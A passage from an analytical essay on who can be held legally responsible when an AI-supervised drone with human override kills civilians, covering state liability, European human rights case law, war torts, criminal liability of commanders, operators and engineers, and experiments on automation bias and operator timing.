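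Courts have a partial remedy for this. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of V.T. and Others v. Azerbaijan* (2026) concerned an officer who died in the 2016 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. His relatives had a forensic report, witness statements and other evidence that Azerbaijani soldiers had captured him after he was wounded and then killed him. The court said that the burden of proof can shift to a state when there is initial evidence against it and the facts lie largely within its knowledge. If the state then withholds crucial documents, judges may draw strong inferences against it. Azerbaijan gave no convincing account of the officer's death and lost the case. A state that refused to produce its supervisor's log would run a similar risk if a court could hear the case.

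Legislators could also gain access to the records. Malik and colleagues observe that a state can hold all the evidence needed for international attribution without disclosing any of it at home. For offensive autonomous cyber weapons, they propose that a government notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising deployment. The committee could then privately question the people who had reviewed the decision. They compared six oversight bodies in democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. A similar rule for armed drones would help only if the committee published enough for the families to use.

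### Finding a court

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented, and joining the Geneva Conventions does not count as consent. If the families sue in their own country, state immunity will probably block the claim, because it generally protects a state from being sued in another state's courts over what its armed forces did in war. The ICJ confirmed this in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts should not have heard claims against Germany over Nazi crimes. This immunity does not apply in a state's own courts, but national law may still protect the state. The US Federal Tort Claims Act, for example, excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in wartime.

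The European Court of Human Rights is more promising, because individuals can bring claims and states cannot plead immunity. However, it can only hear claims against states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and the victims must have been within the defendant's "jurisdiction" when they died. Outside a state's territory, this usually means that the state controlled the area or had authority and control over the victims.

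Recent rulings differ on whether victims of attacks fall within the attacking state's jurisdiction. In *Aliyev v. Armenia (dec.)* (2023), the court rejected claims from people whose villages Armenian forces had allegedly bombed and shelled during the same fighting in 2016, finding that Armenia controlled neither the area nor the individuals. In the 2025 case against Russia, however, its Grand Chamber held that extensive and strategically planned attacks across Ukraine had brought the victims within Russia's jurisdiction. Khachatryan reads this as closing a loophole for attacks on civilians.

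That reading now looks too optimistic. In June 2026, seven judges in the case of the captured officer held that the 2025 ruling rested on the circumstances of a distinct conflict, and they kept to the earlier approach for shelling in Nagorno-Karabakh. They accepted jurisdiction over the officer's death only because the soldiers had been close to him or had him under their control.

The families in the truck would therefore have a difficult case if the drone flew during a short outburst of fighting, and a better one if it was part of a long, planned campaign. They could also argue that following one truck is different from shelling a village. The court has accepted jurisdiction where a state's agents exercised control over a victim's life "in a situation of proximate targeting". Its list of cases, *Article 1 all updates*, includes the poisoning of a man in the United Kingdom by Russian agents.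 The override might support a comparison with such cases, since the operator briefly had the power to spare the particular people in the truck. But the operator was several hundred kilometres away, so judges could easily decide that the targeting was not proximate.

The families may have more success with a complaint that the state never investigated. In *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), the court found that it had no jurisdiction over the five days of fighting in Georgia in which a photojournalist was killed, but that Russia had still breached its duty to investigate his death. In 2021 it had also recognised that Germany had a duty to investigate civilian deaths from an airstrike abroad. A supervisor's log should make such an investigation much easier, and a state that deleted the log would struggle to claim that it had investigated properly.

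If a court finds a breach, the state must make full reparation for the injury and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not repeat the breach. After the attack on the truck, those assurances might include withdrawing the supervisor until engineers had fixed it. But the claim for reparation usually belongs to the victims' government, which may keep the money or trade the claim away in peace talks. A human rights court can award money to victims directly, as it did for the officer's relatives. In the 2025 case against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights postponed its decision on compensation. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia considered the judgment void, according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*.

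### War torts

In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed a new kind of claim to deal with some of these problems. She first defined war torts as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility. An autonomous weapon might destroy a village or shoot down an airliner although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be criminally liable. Crootof argues that the state should be liable instead, much as a company can owe damages for an industrial accident even if nobody committed a crime.

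This would not help the families if the attack on the truck was a lawful mistake. In a later article, also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) describes an accountability gap in the law of war itself, since nobody is liable for lawful but unintended civilian harm. Crootof would now require states to pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that harm civilians in armed conflict. The families would not need to show that the state had been careless.

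One attraction of this rule is that it would give states a reason to improve their weapons. In the example of 1,000 decisions, 7.4 unlawful attacks went ahead under the better supervisor and 13 under the one that shared the weapon's blind spots. If each attack killed nine people and the state owed $100,000 for each death, the better supervisor would save the state about $5 million:

$$(13 - 7.4) \times 9 \times \$100{,}000 = \$5.04\ \text{million}$$

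The state would have a financial reason to spend up to that amount on the better supervisor, even if a court would have considered the worse one reasonable. These sums are invented to show how the rule could encourage more care than the law on precautions requires.

International law has traditionally tied remedies to illegal acts, as Reisman (2013) notes in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, citing the Chorzów Factory case of 1928. The proposal departs from this principle, and states may resist paying for attacks that the law permits, especially if the enemy deliberately placed its troops among civilians. Abraham (2023), in *Frameworks for Accountability*, worries that borrowing tort law from domestic systems makes the international rules less coherent. He does not reject the comparison, but wants lawyers to adapt the principles behind domestic tort law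 to war.

One moral objection is that states could treat compensation as a price for killing. In the example above, the attack on the truck costs $900,000, which a rich state might gladly pay to destroy a similar truck full of ammunition. Crootof answers part of this objection by keeping war crimes alongside war torts, so paying would not excuse anyone who had committed a crime. The option to pay could still lead a state to launch more lawful attacks that endanger civilians. Courts would also need to settle who could claim compensation and how claimants would prove that a particular drone had caused the harm. Until states agreed to let some court hear these claims, a right to compensation would face the same obstacles as existing claims.

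### What supervision changes in the claim

If the drone had flown with no supervisor and no override, attribution would be the same, because the army would still have launched it. State immunity and the rules on reparation would also be the same. Supervision might slightly improve the argument for jurisdiction in the European court, but it would not give victims a court if they had none.

AI supervision with human override mainly affects whether a state has breached its duty. Because the state receives new information after launch and can stop the attack, it has more ways to fail in that duty, but also more ways to show that it took care. The supervision log can also serve as evidence if it survives and reaches someone outside the army.

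Victims' families would be worst off if the AI supervisor worked well enough for a court to find that the state had been careful, but still failed to notice the victims. The attack would be the state's conduct, and the log might show exactly how it happened, but under existing law the state would owe the families nothing.

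## The criminal responsibility of individuals

Prosecuting an individual is harder than seeking compensation from the deploying state. A government seeking compensation has to show only that the state as a whole failed in its duty, but a prosecutor has to identify a person and prove what that person did, knew and intended. Prosecutors also have little precedent to follow. Marta Bo wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

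### What a war crime requires

The accused must be a human being whose conduct relates to an armed conflict. According to Bo and colleagues, the prosecutor must then prove a serious violation of IHL that is a crime, a guilty state of mind, and a recognised form of responsibility, such as committing the crime, ordering it or helping someone else commit it.

Many breaches of IHL are not crimes. The families' government's best argument against the state was that it had breached its duty to take precautions, but neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes that breach a crime. A prosecutor can use it only as evidence of a crime. For instance, if a commander refused every chance to check what was on the road, a court might infer that the commander meant to hit civilians.

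The two treaties also define the crime of attacking civilians differently. The protocol requires that the attack kill or injure civilians, while the Rome Statute requires only that a person intentionally direct an attack at them, even if it misses. The protocol's crime may be harder to prove with an autonomous weapon, because the prosecutor must connect the deaths to what a particular person did, and it may be unclear why the drone selected that truck.

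Bo cites a more basic doubt from the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who questions whether an attack caused by an AI failure is the user's act at all. This doubt seems weak if the drone stayed in its search zone and attacked a truck, which is what the commander sent it to do. It would be stronger if the drone had left the zone and attacked a house.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The protocol instead requires that the accused acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary extends this word to people who are not certain of a result but accept that it may happen. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly held, in the cases of Radovan Karadžić and Pavle Strugar, that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness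 but not negligence.

The table applies these standards, as Bo and colleagues explain them, to the commander who launched the drone.

| State of mind | The commander | "Wilfully" (Additional Protocol I) | "Intent and knowledge" (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants the drone to kill refugees | Guilty | Guilty |
| Indirect intent | Is virtually certain that it will kill them | Guilty | Guilty |
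| Recklessness | Knows that it may kill them and takes an unjustified risk | Guilty on the ICRC's and the tribunal's reading, which some dispute | Not guilty, according to many scholars |
| Negligence | Never thinks about refugees, but should | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Lawyers in many European countries recognise a further state of mind, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a likely harm, accepts it and goes ahead. Lawyers disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers this, but a state can include it in its own criminal law. A national court might therefore convict a commander whom the International Criminal Court would acquit.

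The phrase "ordinary course of events" becomes difficult when one commander is responsible for many attacks. In the earlier example with the better supervisor, 7.4 unlawful attacks went ahead out of 1,000 attack decisions. The risk in any one decision is below 1%, so nobody could be aware that a particular attack *will* be unlawful. But if the errors are independent, a commander who authorises all 1,000 can be almost sure that at least one will be:

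$$1 - (1 - 0.0074)^{1000} \approx 0.999$$

A court would probably judge each attack separately. Otherwise, any general who planned a long campaign with ordinary artillery would count as intending to kill civilians, since some shells always go astray. The argument for intent gets stronger as the error rate rises. On the road where civilian vehicles far outnumbered army trucks, half of the drone's attacks hit civilian vehicles. A commander who knew this and launched the drone anyway would struggle to convince a court that the attacks were aimed at the army.

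### Command responsibility

Command responsibility looks like a way around these problems, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard of knowledge. A military commander is guilty if:

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed crimes because the commander failed to control them properly
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit those crimes
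- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

Suppose a platoon has been murdering prisoners, and its commander ignores complaints from the nearest village. The commander has killed nobody and may not know the details, but is still guilty if a competent commander would have found out and stopped the killing.

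Command responsibility under Article 28 requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which requires a guilty mind, and the drone has none. The commander's duty to repress crimes also makes little sense here, since nobody can put a drone on trial. Some lawyers still compare an autonomous weapon to a human subordinate. If the drone counted as one of the commander's forces, a prosecutor could argue that the commander should have known from the test results that it would attack civilians. But Bo and colleagues say the comparison conflicts with principles agreed in the CCW's expert group, under which accountability cannot pass to machines and nobody should anthropomorphise these weapons.

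Control is less of an obstacle. The test is whether the commander can actually influence what the subordinate does, and a commander with a working link to a drone may have more influence over it than over frightened soldiers. Jamming weakens that control, but the drone's mistake would not be a crime even if the link were perfect.

With the override, a human subordinate is again involved. Suppose the operator had recognised civilians on two earlier flights and let the drone kill them, and the commander knew this but kept the operator on duty. The commander could then be guilty under Article 28 for what happened to the families in the truck, but only if the operator's failure to cancel was itself a crime, which is uncertain.

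### Command responsibility as a model of control

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), the American military lawyer Matthew Miller (not the philosopher Seumas Miller) uses that doctrine to define meaningful human control. He argues that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger, so the law should require the control needed for responsible command. Under this standard, commanders must be able to understand an autonomous weapon's abilities and limits, explain them to their forces, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

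His example is a weapon that hunts tanks and misidentifies targets slightly more often than a human does. The commander could keep it on stretches of road far from towns, use it when civilian traffic is light, and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as places it may not attack. If it still could not tell tanks from civilian vehicles there, a human would have to approve or supervise its attacks. The commander would also decide beforehand whether it should stop attacking when an enemy jams its communications link.

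Miller accepts that a commander is not criminally liable if a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, and compares this to a guided bomb going astray because of an unexpected fault. But he argues that this can happen only once with a given weapon. After the first accident, commanders must have it investigated and try to prevent another, and they risk prosecution if they keep using the weapon without doing so. If investigators cannot find out why the AI acted as it did, commanders must severely restrict the weapon's use or stop using it.

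This sensibly describes what a good commander does, but "only once" is too optimistic. Suppose the drone attacks a farm lorry in heavy rain, and engineers fix that problem. A month later it attacks a school bus in snow. Lawyers could argue that the second mistake was foreseeable because the drone had already misidentified a civilian vehicle as a military one, or that it was unforeseeable because the drone had never encountered a bus in snow.

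Miller's requirements would also be difficult to enforce under the Rome Statute. An accident is not a crime, so a commander who fails to investigate one has not failed to repress a crime under Article 28. If the commander launches the drone again without an investigation, the stronger charge is that the second launch was reckless, but many scholars think the Statute does not cover recklessness. An army could still put the requirements in its own disciplinary rules, and would not have to prove a war crime to enforce them.

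### The commander who launched the drone

The best charge against the commander is based on the launch. The prosecutor must prove that the commander launched the drone and that the people in the truck were civilians. At the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the commander meant the drone to attack civilians or was virtually certain that it would.

Messages about refugees on the road that night would be powerful evidence, and so would the weapon's manual. Bo and colleagues explain that commanders may generally assume that the people who tested and approved a weapon acted in good faith. But if the manual forbade using the drone where army and civilian trucks share a road, and the commander used it there anyway, a court could treat this as evidence of intent or knowledge.

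A commander who knew only that refugees sometimes used the road was at most reckless. Whether the commander could be convicted would then depend on the court, and the prosecutor would have to show that the risk was unjustified. The supervisory AI's test results could help either side, as they could in a claim against the state.

If the commander forgot to ask about refugees, neither treaty makes this a war crime. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat such behaviour as a disciplinary or administrative offence. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent deaths could cover some cases. But soldiers have immunity from ordinary criminal law for acts of violence that strictly comply with IHL, so the prosecutor might first have to prove that the attack violated IHL.

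Charging the commander with a disproportionate attack would not make the case much easier. The prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, but the commander may have expected an empty road. The Rome Statute also requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive.

### The operator who saw a warning

The operator, who neither launched the drone nor chose the truck, is accused of failing to press a button. Article 28 punishes commanders for failing to act, but it is unclear whether a person can commit the crime of attacking civilians simply by not stopping an attack.

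Bo and colleagues describe a long dispute over criminal liability for omissions. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so. The delegates who negotiated the Rome Statute rejected a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on its requirements. Some national laws punish war crimes committed by omission, so an operator's liability for failing to act may depend on which country holds the trial.

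Even under such a law, the prosecutor would need to prove that the operator had a duty to cancel, was able to do so, and had the required state of mind. The log can record that a warning appeared for four seconds, but not that the operator read or believed it. An operator used to false warnings might honestly have thought that the truck was military. Recklessness would also be hard to prove, because the operator would need to have recognised the risk and decided to take it within those four seconds.

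The case would be much stronger if the operator had watched the truck for two minutes, seen children climb into it and told a colleague that they were not worth the trouble. The operator's knowledge would no longer be in doubt. But at the International Criminal Court, the operator's lawyers could still argue that their client had only failed to act, and that the statute does not punish this.

An army can avoid this problem by having the supervisory AI block every flagged attack until the operator releases it. An operator who recognises the families and releases the attack has then done something to cause their deaths, so the prosecutor no longer has to rely on a disputed rule about omissions.

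### The operator who saw no warning

If the operator received no warning, the prosecutor has to show that the operator learned about the families in some other way. The drone's video might have shown them clearly, or another soldier might have called. Without such evidence, the prosecutor cannot show that the operator intended to harm civilians or consciously risked their lives.

The operator may still have been negligent, for instance by watching a film during the flight. An army could punish that as a breach of discipline, but it would not be a war crime under either treaty. Negligence can also be hard to establish. Bo and colleagues point out that automation bias, complacency and confusing displays may keep users from noticing a risk. If the army had trained the operator to wait for warnings, an operator who did so was following instructions. A prosecutor should then ask who wrote those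 instructions and whether that person knew how many mistakes the supervisory AI missed.

### The engineer who trained the supervisory AI

Suppose the engineer trained the supervisory AI on too few pictures of civilian trucks. If this was an honest or even careless mistake, it was not a war crime. The case is serious if the engineer knew that the AI could not recognise such trucks and concealed this.

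A prosecutor could accuse the engineer of assisting someone else's crime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, assistance includes providing the means for a crime, but the person must act for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who hid bad results to save a contract had a different purpose. And if the commander honestly believed the false results, the commander probably committed no crime, in which case there was none for the engineer to assist.

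The prosecutor might instead treat the engineer as the person who committed the crime. Bo considers the conditions for this unsettled. The engineer may have done the work years earlier, perhaps before the war began, and several people made decisions between the training and the attack. Courts often deal with such gaps by asking what the accused could foresee, but this test may be impossible to apply if nobody can reconstruct why the AI failed.

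It is especially hard to show that a faulty supervisor caused a death. Because the supervisor did not fire, the prosecutor would have to show that a working one would have saved the families. In the earlier example, operators stopped only 70% of the unlawful attacks that the supervisor flagged, so there is a 30% chance that the families would have died even with a warning. A criminal court would probably regard that as reasonable doubt. The causal link would be much clearer if flagged attacks stayed blocked until someone released them.

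National law may offer simpler charges, such as fraud for falsifying the test results. A fraud conviction would punish the engineer for the lie but not for the deaths of the nine people in the truck.

### The official who approved it

The official who conducted the weapons review is even further from the attack, but may have known more than anyone else about the system's weaknesses. The prosecutor would have to prove that the official knew the drone and its supervisor could not distinguish civilian trucks from military ones, approved the system anyway, and so contributed to a crime. As with the engineer, a charge of assistance requires that somebody else committed the crime.

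Article 36 may offer a more direct route. Bo quotes Gaeta's suggestion that the article might also impose its duty on the individuals who develop or acquire a weapon, who could then be criminally responsible for a serious failure to determine whether it was lawful. A court would have to accept this reading before anyone could rely on it, and an official's lawyers would have a strong argument against it because the article refers to what a state party must do.

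The review may matter most in the commander's trial. If the official approved the drone for every kind of road, the commander can say that an expert had declared it safe. But an approval limited to roads closed to civilians becomes evidence against a commander who ignored that limit. Miller thinks that if a higher authority gave a commander an inaccurate assessment of a weapon's reliability, the superior may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly, while the commander remains liable for anything the commander should have known anyway.

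### Heller and Bo on whether the gap matters

Several of these trials would end in acquittal, and possibly nobody would be convicted. Heller (2023) thinks critics judge such outcomes against an idealised human soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger. He argues that real soldiers are nothing like this, and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than they do.

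Heller, whom Bo quotes, considers the responsibility gap a concern only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". Nobody is criminally responsible when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions, or when a soldier attacks a vehicle that they sincerely but wrongly believe is an enemy tank. If autonomous weapons recognise targets better, there should be fewer such cases.

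Whether drones leave a larger responsibility gap than human soldiers can depend on how one measures it. In a hypothetical example, soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 30 out of 1,000 attacks, and the law could convict someone in 6 of those cases. Drones do so in 10 out of 1,000, and the law could convict someone in 1. Drones then leave fewer cases in which no one could be convicted (9 rather than 24), but those cases are a larger share of their wrongful attacks (90% rather than 80%).

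| | Wrongful attacks | Someone is criminally responsible | Nobody is | Share with nobody responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 30 | 6 | 24 | 80% |
| Drones | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The number of attacks for which nobody is responsible falls from 24 to 9, but their share rises from 80% to 90%. Heller's argument about fewer mistakes relies on the fall in number. It would be odd to prefer 24 such attacks to 9 because the courts could convict a few more soldiers. But once someone has been killed, their family is half as likely to see anyone convicted.

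Bo agrees that the law already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. War crimes law mainly covers intended harm, and governments often lack the will to pursue anything else. She also doubts that everything called a "mistake" is one. Citing the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, she describes airstrikes in which the commander blames the intelligence, while the specialist who estimated the casualties blames pressure from the commander. Each of them can feel innocent even though the organisation keeps making the same mistakes. AI increases the number of people involved, who then include those who label the training data.

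Bo also objects that human and machine error cannot be cleanly compared. Armies keep much of the relevant information secret, and there are few statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. Many armies also plan to use people and AI together, so a single death can involve both kinds of error. The drone mislabelled the truck, the army allowed the operator only four seconds, and the operator reacted too slowly. Investigators could disagree about whether to count this as a human or a machine error. Bo cites the concept of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier failures in the system made inevitable. The operator's slow reaction may be an example.

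Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that whether machines comply with IHL better than human soldiers is an empirical question to answer separately for each combat situation. Machines may soon do better at sea or in the air, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. A state that wants to use such a weapon must show that it complies with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would. As evidence of how soldiers perform, he cites psychological studies of decisions under stress and statistics on shooting accuracy.

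He accepts that people often trust machines too much, but says this does harm only when the machine's advice is wrong. When the advice is right, the danger is that people ignore it. He therefore wants humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapon. The example of 1,000 attack decisions partly supports him, because fewer unlawful attacks went ahead when the system blocked everything the supervisor flagged than when an operator decided.

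Heller has the better argument about safety, provided that states really do have to prove their case. Bo is right that this will be difficult when the state controls the data and people and machines make mistakes together. But Heller's reply does not address the accountability gap, where Bo's argument is stronger. Heller is right that an honest mistake with a drone leaves no greater gap than one with a rifle, but the comparison fails for an operator who recognises the families and lets the drone kill them. A soldier who recognised them and fired would be guilty of a war crime, while the operator might go free because the weapon did the firing. This could happen even if drones killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do.

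Bo expects criminal law to shift towards punishing people who fail to supervise or who take foreseeable risks. A narrow version would make it a crime to knowingly let an unlawful attack proceed when one has the duty, information and time to stop it. That would cover the operator who watched children climb into the truck. Punishing operators for any foreseeable risk would be much more dangerous, because commanders and designers create most of those risks. Bo warns that courts may blame the nearest operator, a danger Elish called the moral crumple zone. A law on reckless supervision would therefore need to cover the officer who decided that four seconds was enough.

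## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Researchers can test whether four seconds is enough for an operator to recognise that a truck is carrying families. Most of the relevant experiments use simpler tasks, such as sorting factory parts or identifying aircraft on a screen, but they still show several ways a person with an override can fail to change the outcome.

### The human's share in an outcome

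Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person adds to what a machine does. The two engineers at Tel Aviv University apply it to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a human approves or vetoes its attacks. The human's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

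where $X$ is the human's decision and $Y$ is the machine's classification. $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain result has an entropy of 0. $H(X)$ is an observer's uncertainty about what the human will decide, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows how the machine classified the object.

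The share measures how much of the operator's decision an observer can't predict from the machine's recommendation. It is 0 if the operator always does what the machine recommends and 1 if the operator ignores the machine.

Douer and Meyer later used the following case in an experiment. An inspector has to reject defective factory parts, which make up 40% of the total. Without help, the inspector classifies 69% of the parts correctly. A machine gets 87% right, and shows a red light for parts it classifies as defective and a green light for the others. Accepting a defective part costs more than rejecting a good one.

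An inspector who combined both sources of information perfectly would reject about 98% of the parts with a red light and 1% of those with a green light. An observer who can't see the light knows only that the inspector rejects about 42% of all parts, which leaves 0.983 bits of uncertainty about each decision. Once the observer sees the light, only 0.116 bits remain:

$$\frac{0.116}{0.983} \approx 0.12$$

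The inspector makes every final decision but has only a 12% share in the results. Douer and Meyer found the same pattern for the weapon. The human's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

The share rises if the operator and the weapon's designers disagree about what matters. With a machine three times as good as the human, it rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% if the operator requires far more or far less evidence before attacking than the designers set the machine to require. An operator who cares much more about civilian deaths than the designers did can therefore make a large difference, even if the operator is less accurate than the machine.

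A large share is not always good, since an operator who decided each attack by flipping a coin would have a share of 1. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it is little help in judging the attack on the truck. An operator who almost always follows the machine has a tiny share, but that does not excuse them if they watch children climb into a truck and let the drone destroy it.

Douer and Meyer's model also leaves out time. It can therefore give the same share to a human who must approve each attack as to one who can only veto it, although the two roles differ greatly when time is short.

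### People who interfere with a better machine

The model assumes that people combine information perfectly. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested it on 60 students, who played the inspector by judging the length of a rectangle on a screen. Half of them saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart. Each student classified 100 parts with help from a weak machine and 100 with help from a good one.

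The last column below converts Douer and Meyer's measure of joint performance into approximate accuracy, assuming equal accuracy on good and defective parts.

| Student's accuracy alone | Machine's accuracy alone | Share the model predicts | Share measured | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 71% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 84% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 90% |

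The model's predictions were close except when students with the harder task used the good machine. These students took a 46% share instead of the predicted 12%. They did slightly worse than the machine alone, so they would have done better by looking only at the light.

This is a problem for anyone who assumes that more human involvement means more protection. If the supervisory AI is much better than the operator at recognising civilian trucks, an operator who often overrules it may cause more deaths. But the students who were as good as their machine reached 90% when working with it, which neither could do alone. They and the machine had separate information about each part. A drone operator who sees only the video that both AI systems have already analysed would probably add less.

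### Accepting wrong advice

The students relied too little on a good machine, but people can also make the opposite mistake. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. They can show it by acting on a false recommendation, or by failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied false recommendations in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, which the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

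People who knew least about AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while experts know when to check it.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice may be right. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants had correctly identified just over half of the aircraft on average, which is barely better than guessing, and someone that uncertain could reasonably follow almost any adviser.

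*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and performance in practice.

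The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in training. The description made little difference to the young civilians. The cadets' response is encouraging because a good operator should trust a supervisor more if it has passed serious tests.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered in return for a small course bonus, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%.

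The low error rate may also understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because Kahn and colleagues' figures seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, about 11% of cadets and about 35% of civilians who had the right answer gave it up when the AI disagreed.

The same problem affects a second finding, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so cadets should have received advice in about 524 rounds. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they appear to have included rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The real rejection rate is probably much lower.

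The drone's operator may be more biased than these cadets. Participants in both surveys had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas the operator doesn't see the truck until the drone has labelled it as military. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision first.

Neither survey could test what happens when a machine fails to give an alert, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. In the truck case, a missing warning from the supervisory AI may be more dangerous than a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Operators would probably catch a smaller share of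 an excellent supervisory AI's mistakes, although it would make fewer of them.

### Attention over a long shift

The surveys took minutes, while an operator might watch a screen for hours while every attack looks lawful. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising automation gradually damages the abilities it requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency.

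Much of their evidence comes from people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. These agents often ask for permission, and users who receive many requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. In one study they cite, experienced software developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the plan or the tests are wrong.

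A drone operator could easily develop a similar habit. In the example of 1,000 attack decisions, an operator who dismissed every warning from the better supervisor would be right almost three-quarters of the time and might go weeks without learning of a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and programmers aren't soldiers, so their paper makes this danger plausible but doesn't show how fast an operator's attention would decline.

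### One operator with several drones

A lapse of attention matters more if one person supervises several weapons. Participants in the aircraft and factory experiments dealt with one decision at a time. The invented numbers below illustrate why those experiments may make the job look easier than it is.

Suppose an operator needs 2 seconds to notice a warning and 5 seconds to judge it. Each drone produces a warning every 5 minutes on average, at random moments.

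| Drones per operator | Time spent on warnings | Warnings that arrive while the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 14% | 14% |
| 12 | 28% | 28% |

If one person supervised 12 drones, more than a quarter of the warnings would have to wait, and a warning that waits even a few seconds may be useless. An officer planning shifts might still conclude that one person is enough, because the operator would be idle for almost three-quarters of the time.

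Real warnings would also come in clusters. If a column of refugees crossed an area that all 12 drones were searching, several drones might find trucks within the same minute. The operator would then have the least time for each warning just when mistakes were most likely. An army should therefore base the number of drones per operator on the busiest minute it expects, and test operators under that load.

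### Nine seconds of work in six seconds

Even an alert operator with a single drone may be too slow, for example if the supervisory AI detects a problem 6 seconds before impact (again an invented figure).

| Step | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the operator | 1 | 1 |
| The operator notices it | 2 | 3 |
| The operator judges the target | 5 | 8 |
| The command to cancel reaches the drone | 1 | 9 |

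Messages take up two of the six seconds, leaving the operator four, as in the drone case. The operator takes two seconds to notice the warning, which leaves two for a judgement that takes five. The command therefore arrives three seconds after the truck has exploded.

The warning has to come earlier, at least 9 seconds before impact. A faster communication link would not be enough, because even if messages travelled instantly, the operator would need 7 seconds and have 6. Even a 9-second warning is too short if 5 seconds is only the typical time for a judgement, since about half of judgements would take longer and the command would then come too late.

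A person may also need more than five seconds to identify a target. The aircraft surveys gave people 7 or 10 seconds to check three features, and the cadets misidentified almost a quarter of the practice aircraft even with no time limit. A blurred truck among other traffic may well be harder to identify.

Taking over would need more time than cancelling, because a person can take over safely only if they are aware enough of the situation, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). If gaining that awareness took 3 more seconds, the operator would be 6 seconds late instead of 3.

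The supervisory AI could pause every flagged attack until the operator releases it. This works only if the drone can still turn away when the AI detects the problem, but an onboard computer can give that order without waiting for a message.

| What happens | Attack continues unless cancelled | Attack pauses until released |
|---|---|---|
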